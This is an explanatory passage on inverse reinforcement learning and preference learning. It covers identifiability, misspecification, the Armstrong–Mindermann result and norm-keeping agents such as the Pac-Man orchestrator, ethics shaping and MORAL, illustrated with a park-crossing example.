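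Abbeel and Ng guarantee only how well their algorithm performs, and acknowledge that it may not recover the true reward. That guarantee is enough for getting a robot to cross the park acceptably, but not for learning what people value.

Their guarantee can also require a lot of data. With 15 features and a discount factor of 0.9, their formula gives about 19,000 as the number of demonstrations needed to be 95 per cent sure of coming within a tenth of the largest possible total reward. This is a worst case, and in their best-known experiment they used one demonstration at a time.

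In that experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car on a motorway for two minutes in each of five styles. The car always went faster than the traffic, so it had to change lanes or leave the road to avoid collisions. The 15 features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane.

| Driving style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learner | Learned weight on collisions |
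|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoids other cars | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hits as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The last two demonstrations contain equal amounts of collision, but the driver was aiming at cars in one and ignoring them in the other. The learned weight on collisions is more than ten times larger for the driver who aimed at them. A method that only counted collisions would have missed this difference. However, the theory does not guarantee that the weights are meaningful, and a person chose each policy by inspection after 30 rounds of the loop. The algorithm learned to ram cars as readily as it learned to avoid them, because it does not evaluate which demonstrations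 are worth following.

### Allowing for inconsistent behaviour

Suppose everyone in the park had the same reward and always took the route they thought best. Since people use both routes, the routes would have to be equally good, which would make b exactly 2a. That wouldn't explain why four times as many people go the long way. Real behaviour is usually inconsistent in this way, and often the only reward that makes all of it optimal is a useless one, such as zero everywhere.

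Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that people choose better paths more often but not always. The probability of a path grows with the exponential of its total reward:

P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many patterns of behaviour would match the demonstrators' average features. This formula gives the one with the most entropy, which is the one that includes no preference beyond what the averages require.

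In the park, the long route has a reward of −4a and the short route −2a − b. Z cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

P(long) / P(short) = exp(−4a) / exp(−2a − b) = exp(b − 2a)

Since 80 per cent of people take the long route and 20 per cent the short one, this ratio is 4, so b − 2a = ln 4, or about 1.39.

These people mind trampling a flower bed more than walking two extra steps, by 1.39 units of reward. The size of a unit depends on how consistently people choose. If the difference were 0, they would split evenly between the routes. If it were 1, 73 per cent would go the long way, and at 1.39, 80 per cent do. This difference does not determine a or b separately.

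With more paths and features, the learner finds the weights by repeated correction. It compares how often each feature appears in the demonstrations with how often its current weights predict it will appear, and changes each weight in proportion to the difference. If it began with weights that gave the two routes equal value, it would predict 0.5 trampled beds per crossing. People trample only 0.2, so it would increase the penalty for trampling. In an environment without randomness, this procedure cannot settle on weights that are only locally best. For environments with randomness, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on how people behave.

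They tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS positions they recorded for 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described the types of road and turn on each route. The model trained on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the route of each remaining trip from its start and end. Its predictions overlapped with the real routes for 79 per cent of their distance, compared with 72 per cent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. It got at least nine-tenths of the route right on 53 per cent of trips, compared with 43 per cent for the fastest-route model.

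The learned preferences therefore add some accuracy, but most of it comes from knowing that taxi drivers want to arrive quickly. The same approach has since been used on a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust report that Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn a reward with 360 million parameters, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of IRL.

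### Asking people which behaviour is better

Demonstrations provide little information about options that people never take. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who always picks action *a* over *b* and *c*. The learner cannot tell from this whether *b* is nearly as good as *a* or far worse than *c*, which it will need to know if *a* is unavailable.

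In preference-based learning, people instead compare two behaviours and say which is better. The standard formula for turning these judgements into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

With only two options, this is the same as the maximum entropy formula. If 80 per cent of people said that the long route was better, the learner would again get b − 2a = ln 4, but from people's opinions instead of their walking. Training adjusts the reward function until the recorded judgements are as probable as possible. People can also judge things they could not do or would never do, such as crossing the park through three flower beds. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, uses the same formula.

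Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use comparisons to learn what each value means in a given setting, representing each value as a separate reward function. They then use demonstrations to learn a particular agent's value system, which is how much weight the agent gives to each value. In one of their two simulations, a firefighter in a burning high-rise has to balance professionalism (following good practice, such as containing a fire only with the right equipment) against proximity (saving people whatever the consequences).

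The learner received 10,000 comparisons for each value. Its reward functions ranked at least 98 per cent of new pairs correctly for every mixture of the two values tested. It then recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within 0.002. In the other simulation, on part of Shanghai's road network, the learned policies matched the agents' route choices exactly, but some of the weights were wrong. One agent gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the learner estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time there also tend to save fuel, so different weights lead to the same routes.

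These conditions were easy because the agents were programs that chose in the way the method assumes, and the algorithm worked from their exact policies instead of a sample of their behaviour. Each comparison also included an exact figure for how much better one option was. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could approximate this figure by rating each option on a scale, but they have not yet tried it.

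### What the learner has to assume

The first assumption is that the learner has the right features. Suppose the long route through the park is also shady, but the features record only steps and flower beds. Some people choose that route for the shade, and the learner attributes their choice to concern for the flowers. It will still predict behaviour well in this park, but in a park where the flower beds are in the shade, it will wrongly expect these people to avoid the beds.

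Abbeel and Ng show that if the features capture the true reward except for a small error, the agent's performance falls short of the demonstrator's by an amount proportional to that error. In principle, a designer could allow any reward by giving every combination of state and action its own feature, but the agent could then not apply what it learned about one flower bed to the next. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. The network can learn that two features matter only in combination, but it still cannot use information that nobody recorded.

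The learner also needs a correct model of the environment, because it has to work out which other paths people could have taken and where those would have led. It has to interpret people's choices according to how they thought the environment worked, which may differ from how it does work. If snow covers a flower bed, a person may walk over it without knowing it is there. A learner that assumes everyone can see the bed will wrongly infer that the person doesn't care about the flowers.

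Finally, the learner needs a model of how people choose, and the same behaviour can lead to different conclusions under different models. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their formula compares whole routes, so it gives each a probability of one third. An alternative used in earlier work applies the exponential to one decision at a time, and it predicts that half the drivers will take the separate route and a quarter will take each of the others. If drivers did split this way, the alternative model would rate all three routes equally, while Ziebart and colleagues' model would rate the separate route higher by ln 2, or 0.69. On the taxi data, the whole-route model did slightly better, matching 79 per cent of the distance driven compared with 77 per cent for the alternative.

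Even people's inconsistency has more than one explanation. Rawat and Rust point out that economists independently arrived at the same exponential formula by assuming that people always choose what is best for them but know things the researcher does not. On this reading, the 20 per cent who trample the flowers may have good reasons, such as a train to catch. The formula fits equally well if their choices are mistakes, which a robot should not imitate.

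The learner must also make an assumption about how random people's choices are. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a wrong assumption only rescales the reward. If people choose half as consistently as the learner assumes, every weight in the learned reward is half its true size. The weights' relative importance stays the same, so an agent that uses only the learned reward still prefers the same policy.

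The error matters when a designer adds the learned reward to a task reward written by hand. If the porters' true bonus for helping is 1.5 and the learner estimates 0.75, which is below the threshold of 1, the hospital robot drives past. According to *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers commonly treat the level of randomness as known, although real demonstrations may come from people and institutions with different levels of randomness.

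Some researchers try to learn people's typical errors along with their rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) criticises this work for assuming that people's policies stay fixed over time. A newcomer to the park may take the short route for a week before finding the other one. A learner that treats that week as settled behaviour will underestimate how much the newcomer cares about flowers.

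## Does behaviour contain enough information to reveal values?

In the park, the 80:20 split between the routes fixes b − 2a at about 1.39 but does not determine a, the penalty for a step, or b, the penalty for trampling a bed. Another million crossings at the same place would make the estimate of b − 2a more precise but leave a and b as uncertain as before. The reward function is therefore not identifiable, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would not single it out.

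Ng and Russell recognised in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any observed policy is optimal under many reward functions. One of these is zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This convention excludes the zero reward, but the observed behaviour doesn't show that the reward function it selects is the true one.

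### Different rewards, same behaviour

Three changes to a reward leave the best policy as it was:

- **Rescaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- **Potential-based shaping** gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Whatever the agent gains by entering a state, it pays back on leaving.
- **Redistribution** moves reward between the chance outcomes of one action. If two outcomes are equally likely, adding 1 to the reward for one and taking 1 from the other makes no difference on average.

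Suppose that b is 2.77, that there is no discounting, and that the flower bed has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has 0. Ignoring the penalty for each step, walking onto the bed now gives a reward of 5 − 2.77 = 2.23, and walking off it gives −5. The total is still −2.77, so people choose exactly as before. But anyone who read the rewards one at a time would conclude that people enjoy stepping on flowers.

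Ng, Harada and Russell introduced shaping in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate proved a stricter result about all three changes together. Two reward functions rank every policy in the same order exactly when some combination of the three changes turns one into the other.

People's inconsistency helps the learner. If everyone took the long route, the learner would know only that it was better. It can also infer how much better from an 80:20 split, provided that people choose according to the exponential formula. The zero reward no longer fits, since it predicts an even split.

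Even then, the shaping problem remains, because the formula depends only on the differences between the options in each state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) deals with this by adding a normalisation, a rule that picks one reward to represent the whole family. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the underlying theorem from finite to continuous sets of states. In a single fixed environment, even perfect knowledge of the policy is compatible with any amount of shaping and with any reward for situations the demonstrator never reaches. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), a reward that depends only on the state can avoid the shaping problem, up to a constant, but only if the environment has the right structure.

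This ambiguity matters only when the robot moves to a different environment or when somebody wants to know what people value. In the environment where it learned, every reward left in the family ranks the policies in the same order, so the robot can use any of them.

### What a second site adds

At a second site in the park, the detour takes 4 extra steps instead of 2, and people split evenly between the routes. The formula then gives b = 4a, so one flower bed is worth four steps. Combined with b − 2a = 1.39 from the first site, this makes 2a = 1.39, so a is about 0.69 and b about 2.77.

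Amin and Singh (2016) generalised this approach in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They separate two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity comes from how a reward is written down, for instance its scale, and they consider it superficial. Experimental ambiguity comes from having observed people in too few environments. If the learner can choose any environments, the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. In a simple maze, their method did much better than inference from a single environment.

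Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a similar result for people who choose by the exponential formula. Observing them in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. This is because the reward that shaping adds on entering a state and the reward it subtracts on leaving cancel only for one discount factor and one set of transition probabilities, so changing either reveals the shaping. A reward that is not fully identified may still be enough, since Rawat and Rust report a 2022 proof that it will work in a new environment if it was learned from sufficiently varied ones.

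A robot rarely gets to choose its environments, so Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied an agent that acts for a person in one task after another. Whenever the agent surprises the person by acting worse than they would have, the person demonstrates what they wanted. The agent therefore learns about a value only when getting it wrong has made a difference. The aim is to keep the number of surprises low.

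All these results assume that the learner knows how people turn their wants into choices. Suppose the detour at the second site starts behind a hedge, and a third of people never notice it and take the short route by default. The even split then means that three in four of those who see both routes go round. Their odds of 3 to 1 give b − 4a = ln 3, or 1.10, instead of 0. With the first site unchanged, a falls to 0.14 and b to 1.67, so the same crossings now imply that a flower bed is worth nearly 12 steps instead of four.

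A third site could distinguish between the two models. If the detour there takes 6 extra steps and also starts behind a hedge, the original model predicts that 20 per cent of people will go round, and the hedge model predicts 46 per cent. One might hope that testing enough sites would eliminate every wrong model in this way.

### Separating what people want from how badly they pursue it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this hope fails. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the policy, though they generously assume that it knows what the person would do in every state. It then has to work out which pair produced that behaviour.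 In the park, at least five kinds of pair fit the behaviour.

| Pair | What people want | How they go about it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Few steps and unharmed flowers | They usually pick the better route |
| Reversed | Many steps and trampled flowers | They usually pick the worse route |
| Indifferent | Nothing | They follow a fixed routine |
| Greedy | At each moment, to do exactly what they are doing | They always succeed |
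| Anti-greedy | At each moment, not to do what they are doing | They always fail |

The argument runs as follows:

1. Any reward function fits any behaviour. For every reward, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy anyway.
2. The learner therefore needs some further principle, and the obvious one is Occam's razor, a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.
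3. Applying the planner to the reward yields the policy. A program for the pair is thus almost a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
4. The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs are about as simple as that limit allows. Each needs only the policy and a short instruction, such as "give 1 point for whatever the policy does".
5. The reversed pair is about as simple as the ordinary one. It puts a minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner, and the two cancel.
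6. The pair that people would recognise as correct is probably more complex than the three in step 4, because it has to record how large each human bias is.

Simplicity therefore favours explanations that nobody believes, and gives no reason to prefer the correct reward to its exact opposite. Observing more sites does not help, because a person who wants to trample flowers but reliably chooses the wrong route will go round 80 per cent of the time at the first site, 50 per cent at the second and 20 per cent at the third, as the ordinary pair predicts.

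The indifferent planner can compress the data almost as well as the correct explanation. It can contain that whole explanation, use it to compute each action, and still be labelled "wants nothing", so it predicts equally well and is hardly any longer. Requiring a good explanation to compress the data therefore doesn't exclude this planner, though it does exclude a bare list of actions, which could not predict thousands of crossings as a few facts about what people want could.

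Steps 3 to 5 assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single character. Step 6 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by citing an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to contain such details. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when somebody argues with them. Even without the conjecture, step 5 leaves a learner unable to tell a value from its opposite, which is already a serious problem.

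Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, show that for any policy an agent adopts, at least one reward function that fits the observed behaviour would give that policy a loss of at least half the maximum possible.

Yet people work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation, such as roughly what counts as a sensible choice. Every inverse reinforcement learning algorithm makes a normative assumption too. The exponential formula, for instance, excludes the reversed planner by assuming that people choose better options more often, which is surely true of most people most of the time. The theorem allows such algorithms to succeed, but only by relying on an assumption that no amount of behaviour could establish.

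### How wrong may the assumed model be?

The exponential formula does not describe people's choices exactly. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each common model of choice can tolerate, given unlimited data. These models include Boltzmann rationality, which applies the exponential formula to one decision at a time, and maximum causal entropy, a version of Ziebart and colleagues' approach for environments with randomness.

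| Assumed model | The learner still finds the best policy if | The learner still ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | The model is exactly right | Never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann rationality | People take the best action more often than any other, in every state | Only the level of randomness is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition exists | Only the level of randomness is wrong |

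The condition for Boltzmann rationality allows people to err in many ways, as long as they choose the best action more often than any other. The hedge breaks even this condition, because the long route at the second site is better by 1.10 but people take it only half the time. The learner therefore rates the two routes equally.

No such tolerance exists for mistakes about the discount factor or how the environment works. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that even a small mistake of this kind can make the learned reward very wrong, although in 2022 they had expected it to do little harm. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies alike, to 1. If the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the learned reward is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5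 from the true one, a distance they call very large.

Shaping is again the cause. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can add a penalty of 900 for stepping onto a flower bed and a bonus of 1,000 for stepping off it one step later. The discounted bonus is worth 900, so the two cancel and the fit is unchanged. If the true factor is 0.91, the bonus is worth 910. Each trampled bed then brings a net gain of 10, which outweighs the 2.77 lost by trampling it, so a robot with this reward will seek out flower beds.

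Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as misleading. If 51 people in 100 take the long route, the learner infers a slight preference for it, but if two of them switch, it infers a slight preference for the short one. The reversal matters less when people are nearly indifferent, because a mistake then does them little harm. It matters more when they care a great deal but choose erratically, and the split alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

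These are worst cases. Few learners would pick a reward with penalties of 900, and a learner with only the two weights a and b cannot represent such a reward. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the set still contains the true reward. That condition is hard to check for human values.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who tried many models of human bias from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. In other experiments, Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that a learner can fail catastrophically in some cases if it is wrong about which options people had, the mistake that the hedge causes. Skalse and Abate conclude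 that researchers who want to know people's preferences should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and examine each learned reward carefully.

### Learning people's biases, or asking them

One remedy is to build known biases into the model, though this corrects only for the biases that researchers anticipate. Most algorithms assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting, with a higher rate for short delays than for long ones, describes people better. Evans and colleagues (2016) developed a way to infer rewards from people who discount in roughly this way, and Singh and colleagues (2018) did the same for people who are sensitive to risk.

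Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases from data instead, learning the planner in one step and the reward in another. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two assumptions that make this possible. The learner can start from a nearly rational planner and adjust it to fit the behaviour, or it can first study people in tasks where it already knows what they want. In the park, a researcher could ask volunteers to reach the far gate without touching a flower and count how many miss the path behind the hedge. The theorem does not rule this out, because knowing the goal adds information that behaviour alone does not supply. But the method assumes that people make the same mistakes when nobody has set them a goal. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues found that the approach has significant practical difficulties.

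Asking people to compare options can provide information that watching them walk does not. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they would rather cross an empty lawn in 2 steps or 3, and two-thirds choose 2. The exponential formula then gives a = ln 2, or 0.69, without data from a second site, and the first site gives b = 2.77. The question also shows everyone both options, so neither can be hidden by a hedge. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) provides a general framework for working out how much ambiguity remains when a learner combines several sources like these.

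But an answer to a question is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. A person who wants long walks but always says the opposite of what they mean would give the same answers as an honest person who doesn't want them. Comparisons help only if people mostly mean what they say. That is a reasonable normative assumption, though Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values.

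Demonstrators can also help by trying to be understood. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 58 people to cross a grid of coloured tiles, where some colours were safe and stepping on others lost them 2 points. People who were just playing took efficient routes. Those who knew that a partner would learn from watching them wandered through several safe colours or looped back and forth between them, which showed what they were avoiding. A standard algorithm inferred the true rewards more accurately from the people who were showing, even though it treated their detours as ordinary behaviour. However, the players had only three colours to explain and knew exactly which were safe, whereas people who try to demonstrate honesty or kindness have no such list of acceptable actions.

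### Keeping every reward that fits

Instead of choosing one reward function, a learner can also keep the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with the demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a set from the behaviour of several people, who need not behave perfectly. Someone first specifies a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. The learner then keeps the reward functions under which no demonstrator exceeds their limit.

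We can apply this to the park by treating the people at each site as one demonstrator and measuring everything in steps, so that a is 1 and b is the number of steps a flower bed is worth. We assume that people lose at most half a step per crossing, on average, through poor choices.

- **First site:** 20 per cent take the short route. If b were above 4.5, they would be giving up more than 2.5 steps each, or over half a step on average. If b were below 1.375, the 80 per cent who go round would be losing too much. So b lies between 1.375 and 4.5.
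- **Second site:** half the people take each route, so the routes can differ by at most one step, and b lies between 3 and 5.

Both conditions hold when b is between 3 and 4.5. The robot never learns the exact value, but this range is enough to show that it should go round when the detour adds 2 steps and cut across when it adds 6. If the detour adds 4 steps, the right choice depends on whether b is above or below 4, so the robot has a reason to ask.

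Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of rewards, and that a new demonstrator shrinks it if it adds coverage and has a low enough limit. If some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to perfect behaviour, every reward left in the set makes the perfect policy nearly optimal. Even without a good demonstrator, a finite number of imperfect ones can be enough for this result, provided they fail in sufficiently varied ways. They also construct cases in which a maximum entropy method and a ranking-based method keep a fixed error, while the error of their own method can be made arbitrarily small. Their method did better than the baselines in tests on a grid and on fine-tuning a language model.

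The declared limits replace the model of how people choose, and they exclude the reversed planner, under which people would be doing almost as badly as possible. But the guarantees hold only if the limits are true. If the hedge hides the detour from a third of people, then a flower bed is worth nearly 12 steps and people at the second site lose an average of almost 4 steps per crossing. A limit of half a step would still leave a narrow range of values, but the true value would not be in it. More generous limits avoid this but leave a larger set. A constant reward also satisfies any limits, because all behaviour scores equally well under it, so Kim and colleagues still need further rules to pick a reward that a robot can use.

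## How can an agent pursue its task and still keep to norms it was only shown?

In the park, the robot had to infer its whole reward from what people did. Designers usually know part of the reward. For instance, a hospital can score a robot on its deliveries even if nobody has written down how porters treat visitors. The robot then has a task reward and demonstrations by porters, and it has to learn the porters' norms without copying their slow rounds.

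Researchers published four early designs for such an agent between 2018 and 2022. They tested all four in small simulated worlds, and any demonstrators were computer programs. Later researchers have mostly tried to fix the designs' weaknesses.

### Pac-Man without eating ghosts

In the video game Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Noothigattu and colleagues used a small version with 97 dots and two capsules. A capsule makes the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames, and during that time Pac-Man can eat them for extra points. The researchers treated eating ghosts as wrong, but the learning agent had to work this out from examples. They proceeded in four steps:

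1. They trained a demonstrator on the game score with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost. They then recorded 100 demonstrations, replacing 3 per cent of its moves with random ones to imitate human error.
2. They inferred a reward function from the demonstrations, using Abbeel and Ng's method.
3. They trained a norm-keeping policy on the inferred reward and a reward-seeking policy on the ordinary game score.
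4. They trained an "orchestrator" to decide, at every step, which of the two policies makes the move.

| Event | Game score | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man eats a dot | +10 | +0.003 |
| Pac-Man finishes the maze | +500 | +0.055 |
| Pac-Man eats a scared ghost | +200 | −0.971 |
| A ghost catches Pac-Man | −500 | −0.234 |

The method learned that eating ghosts is bad but overestimated how bad. For the demonstrator, eating a ghost was at most twice as bad as finishing the maze was good, but under the learned weights it is almost 18 times as bad. Both rewards lead Pac-Man to avoid eating ghosts, so the demonstrations do little to distinguish them.

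Over 100 games, the reward-seeking policy averaged 1,675.86 points out of a possible 2,170. The norm-keeping policy ate only 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,268.52 points, out of a possible 1,370 without eating ghosts.

The orchestrator is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns which gives the most reward in which circumstances. Here the only circumstance is the distance to the nearest scared ghost. The designer sets a trade-off parameter, λ, between 0 (always the reward-seeking policy) and 1 (always the norm-keeping one). The bandit's own reward is λ times the learned reward plus (1 − λ) times the game score, including the later rewards expected under each policy.

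Pac-Man ate as many ghosts as it could when λ was 0.215 or less, and almost none when λ was above 0.22. The change is abrupt because every ghost carries the same penalty, so if one is worth eating, the others generally are too. The researchers rescaled the learned reward to match the size of the game's, which makes eating a ghost worth about −930. The immediate gain and loss then cancel when 200(1 − λ) = 930λ, which gives λ = 0.18. Later rewards presumably explain why the observed threshold is higher.

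With moderate values above the threshold, the orchestrator learned to use the reward-seeking policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, switch to the norm-keeping policy while any ghost was scared, and then switch back. This routine is sensible because Pac-Man can break the norm only while a ghost is scared.

This experiment shows that an algorithm can recover a known norm from slightly noisy examples, but not that an agent learned human ethics, because the norm began as a penalty of 1,000 that the researchers wrote by hand. They also made "ghosts eaten" one of only four features and gave the orchestrator the distance to the nearest edible ghost. They say they would have preferred human demonstrations.

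In this experiment, the orchestrator could also improve only slightly on the norm-keeping policy, which already scored 93 per cent of what is possible without eating ghosts because its demonstrator played well. Switching policies would matter more if the demonstrators kept to the norm but played badly, the situation Noothigattu and colleagues had in mind.

### Combining the aims in the data, the reward or the policy

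An orchestrator combines the two aims at the last possible stage. Noothigattu and colleagues also describe two ways of combining them earlier, but tested neither.

| Stage | Procedure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Mix the demonstrations with games by the reward-seeking policy, then infer one reward from all of them | Some of the examples now break the norm |
| Reward | Add the learned reward to the game score, then train one policy | The two rewards need a common scale |
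| Policy | Train two policies and switch between them | Every move has to come from one of the two |

They chose to combine policies so that a person could see which policy selected each move. This helps an engineer tell whether Pac-Man left a ghost alone because of the norm or by chance, but it does not explain why that policy selected one direction over another.

The drawback is that an orchestrator cannot find a compromise that neither policy proposes. Suppose the hospital robot's reward-seeking policy drives past a visitor who has dropped a stick, and its norm-keeping policy stops to help. The robot could also call a porter without slowing down, but if neither policy would do that, the orchestrator cannot choose it. A single policy trained on both rewards could learn to call the porter. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) instead combine rewards so that the agent can reach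 Pareto-optimal behaviour, and accept that people will find its choices harder to interpret.

*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proposes an orchestrator, which selects or blends three policies, one trained for virtue, one for good outcomes and one to obey explicit rules. Someone would still have to decide what the orchestrator should do when the three disagree, as Noothigattu and colleagues did for theirs by setting λ.

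Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. They argue that one can call an agent's action morally right or wrong only by reference to a separate moral standard, such as a reward function that represents morality alone. The reward learned from the Pac-Man demonstrations is not such a standard, because it combines the penalty for eating ghosts with two terms unrelated to ethics, credit for eating dots and a penalty for losing. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that the experiment offers no principled basis for calling any of Pac-Man's behaviour moral.

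The mixture does no harm if the programmer only wants Pac-Man to spare the ghosts. It would matter in a new maze with a different scoring system, because the learned reward would still include the old game's incentives as well as the norm.

One way to simplify the problem is to treat the task reward as known and infer only the constraints. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) start from this assumption in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, although the Q-values their agent learns still combine reward with safety. Other researchers infer norms from behaviour and write them as logical statements, an approach that *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes.

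### Rewarding what most people do

Good demonstrations of a particular task are expensive to collect. A shop that wants a robot to fetch groceries would have to record many people shopping there, but anyone can record people walking around a commercial district. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to learn norms from this kind of everyday behaviour. They assume that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are trying to do. If people with many different aims all avoid an action, they are probably following a norm rather than avoiding it because of their task.

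Their method, ethics shaping, estimates how likely people are to take each action in each state. During training, it compares these probabilities with the agent's own and adjusts the task reward in two cases:

- **Penalty:** the agent is more likely than people to take the action, and people almost never take it.
- **Bonus:** the agent is less likely than people to take the action, and people nearly always take it.

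The size of the adjustment depends on how much the agent's probabilities differ overall from people's. All other actions keep their ordinary reward, so the agent can still differ from people where they show no strong preference.

Wu and Lin tested ethics shaping on three tasks. In the first, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk, earning 20 for reaching it and −1 for every other step. There are 16 babies on the floor, five of them crying. Moving onto a crying baby's square comforts it, while moving onto any other baby's square hurts it. The room has 48,620 shortest routes, so the robot can usually treat the babies well without taking a longer one. With ethics shaping, it hurt fewer babies and comforted more, and took about as long to learn the task.

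The robot comforted more babies than the simulated people did. They wandered at random and reacted only to babies next to them, while the robot learned to plan a route past several, which gave it an advantage over simply copying them.

The other two tasks take place on a motorway, where the agent drives faster than the traffic. In one, it should avoid injured cats. In the other, it should pick up elderly people with dementia who are trapped among the cars, which it does by driving through their position. The manoeuvre is the same as hitting a cat, so the agent can learn only from the data which to seek and which to avoid. The shaped agent hit significantly fewer cats and rescued significantly more people. Its collisions with cars hardly changed, though its driving score fell slightly in the rescue task.

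As with Pac-Man, the "human" data came from programs that followed the researchers' own rules. In the room with the milk, the programs obeyed the rules about babies 95 per cent of the time. The experiments therefore could not test the assumption that most people behave ethically, because the researchers had built it into the data.

The method also exaggerates majorities. Wu and Lin's formula assumes that each state has one best action, and in their experiments they set the confidence in each observation at 95 per cent. With two possible actions, the odds in favour of the more popular one are then 19 to the power of its lead. If 51 people do one thing and 49 do the other, the lead is 2 and the odds are 361 to 1, which gives the majority's action a probability of 99.7 per cent. The agent could therefore be penalised for doing what nearly half of people do.

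### Several demonstrators and a few questions

Pooling everyone's behaviour hides disagreements between people. Peschl and colleagues use a two-stage method called MORAL (multi-objective reinforced active learning). They keep the demonstrators separate, then ask a person how to balance them.

In the first, it learns one reward function from each demonstrator using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. A neural network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, while the agent learns to make the two indistinguishable. The network's output supplies the reward.

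In the second stage, the agent trains on a weighted sum of these rewards and, if there is one, the task reward. Nobody sets the weights. The algorithm starts with every combination of non-negative weights up to a maximum size equally likely, then repeats three steps:

1. It trains the agent for a while on the average of the weights it considers possible.
2. It shows a person two of the agent's recent runs and asks which is better.
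3. It updates the probability of each set of weights, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose only two sets of weights are possible, and they are equally likely. The person would prefer run A with probability 0.9 under the first set and 0.3 under the second. If the person picks A, the probability of the first set rises from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. Asking would be pointless if both sets predicted the same answer, so the algorithm looks for pairs of runs that would rule out many possible weights whichever run the person picks.

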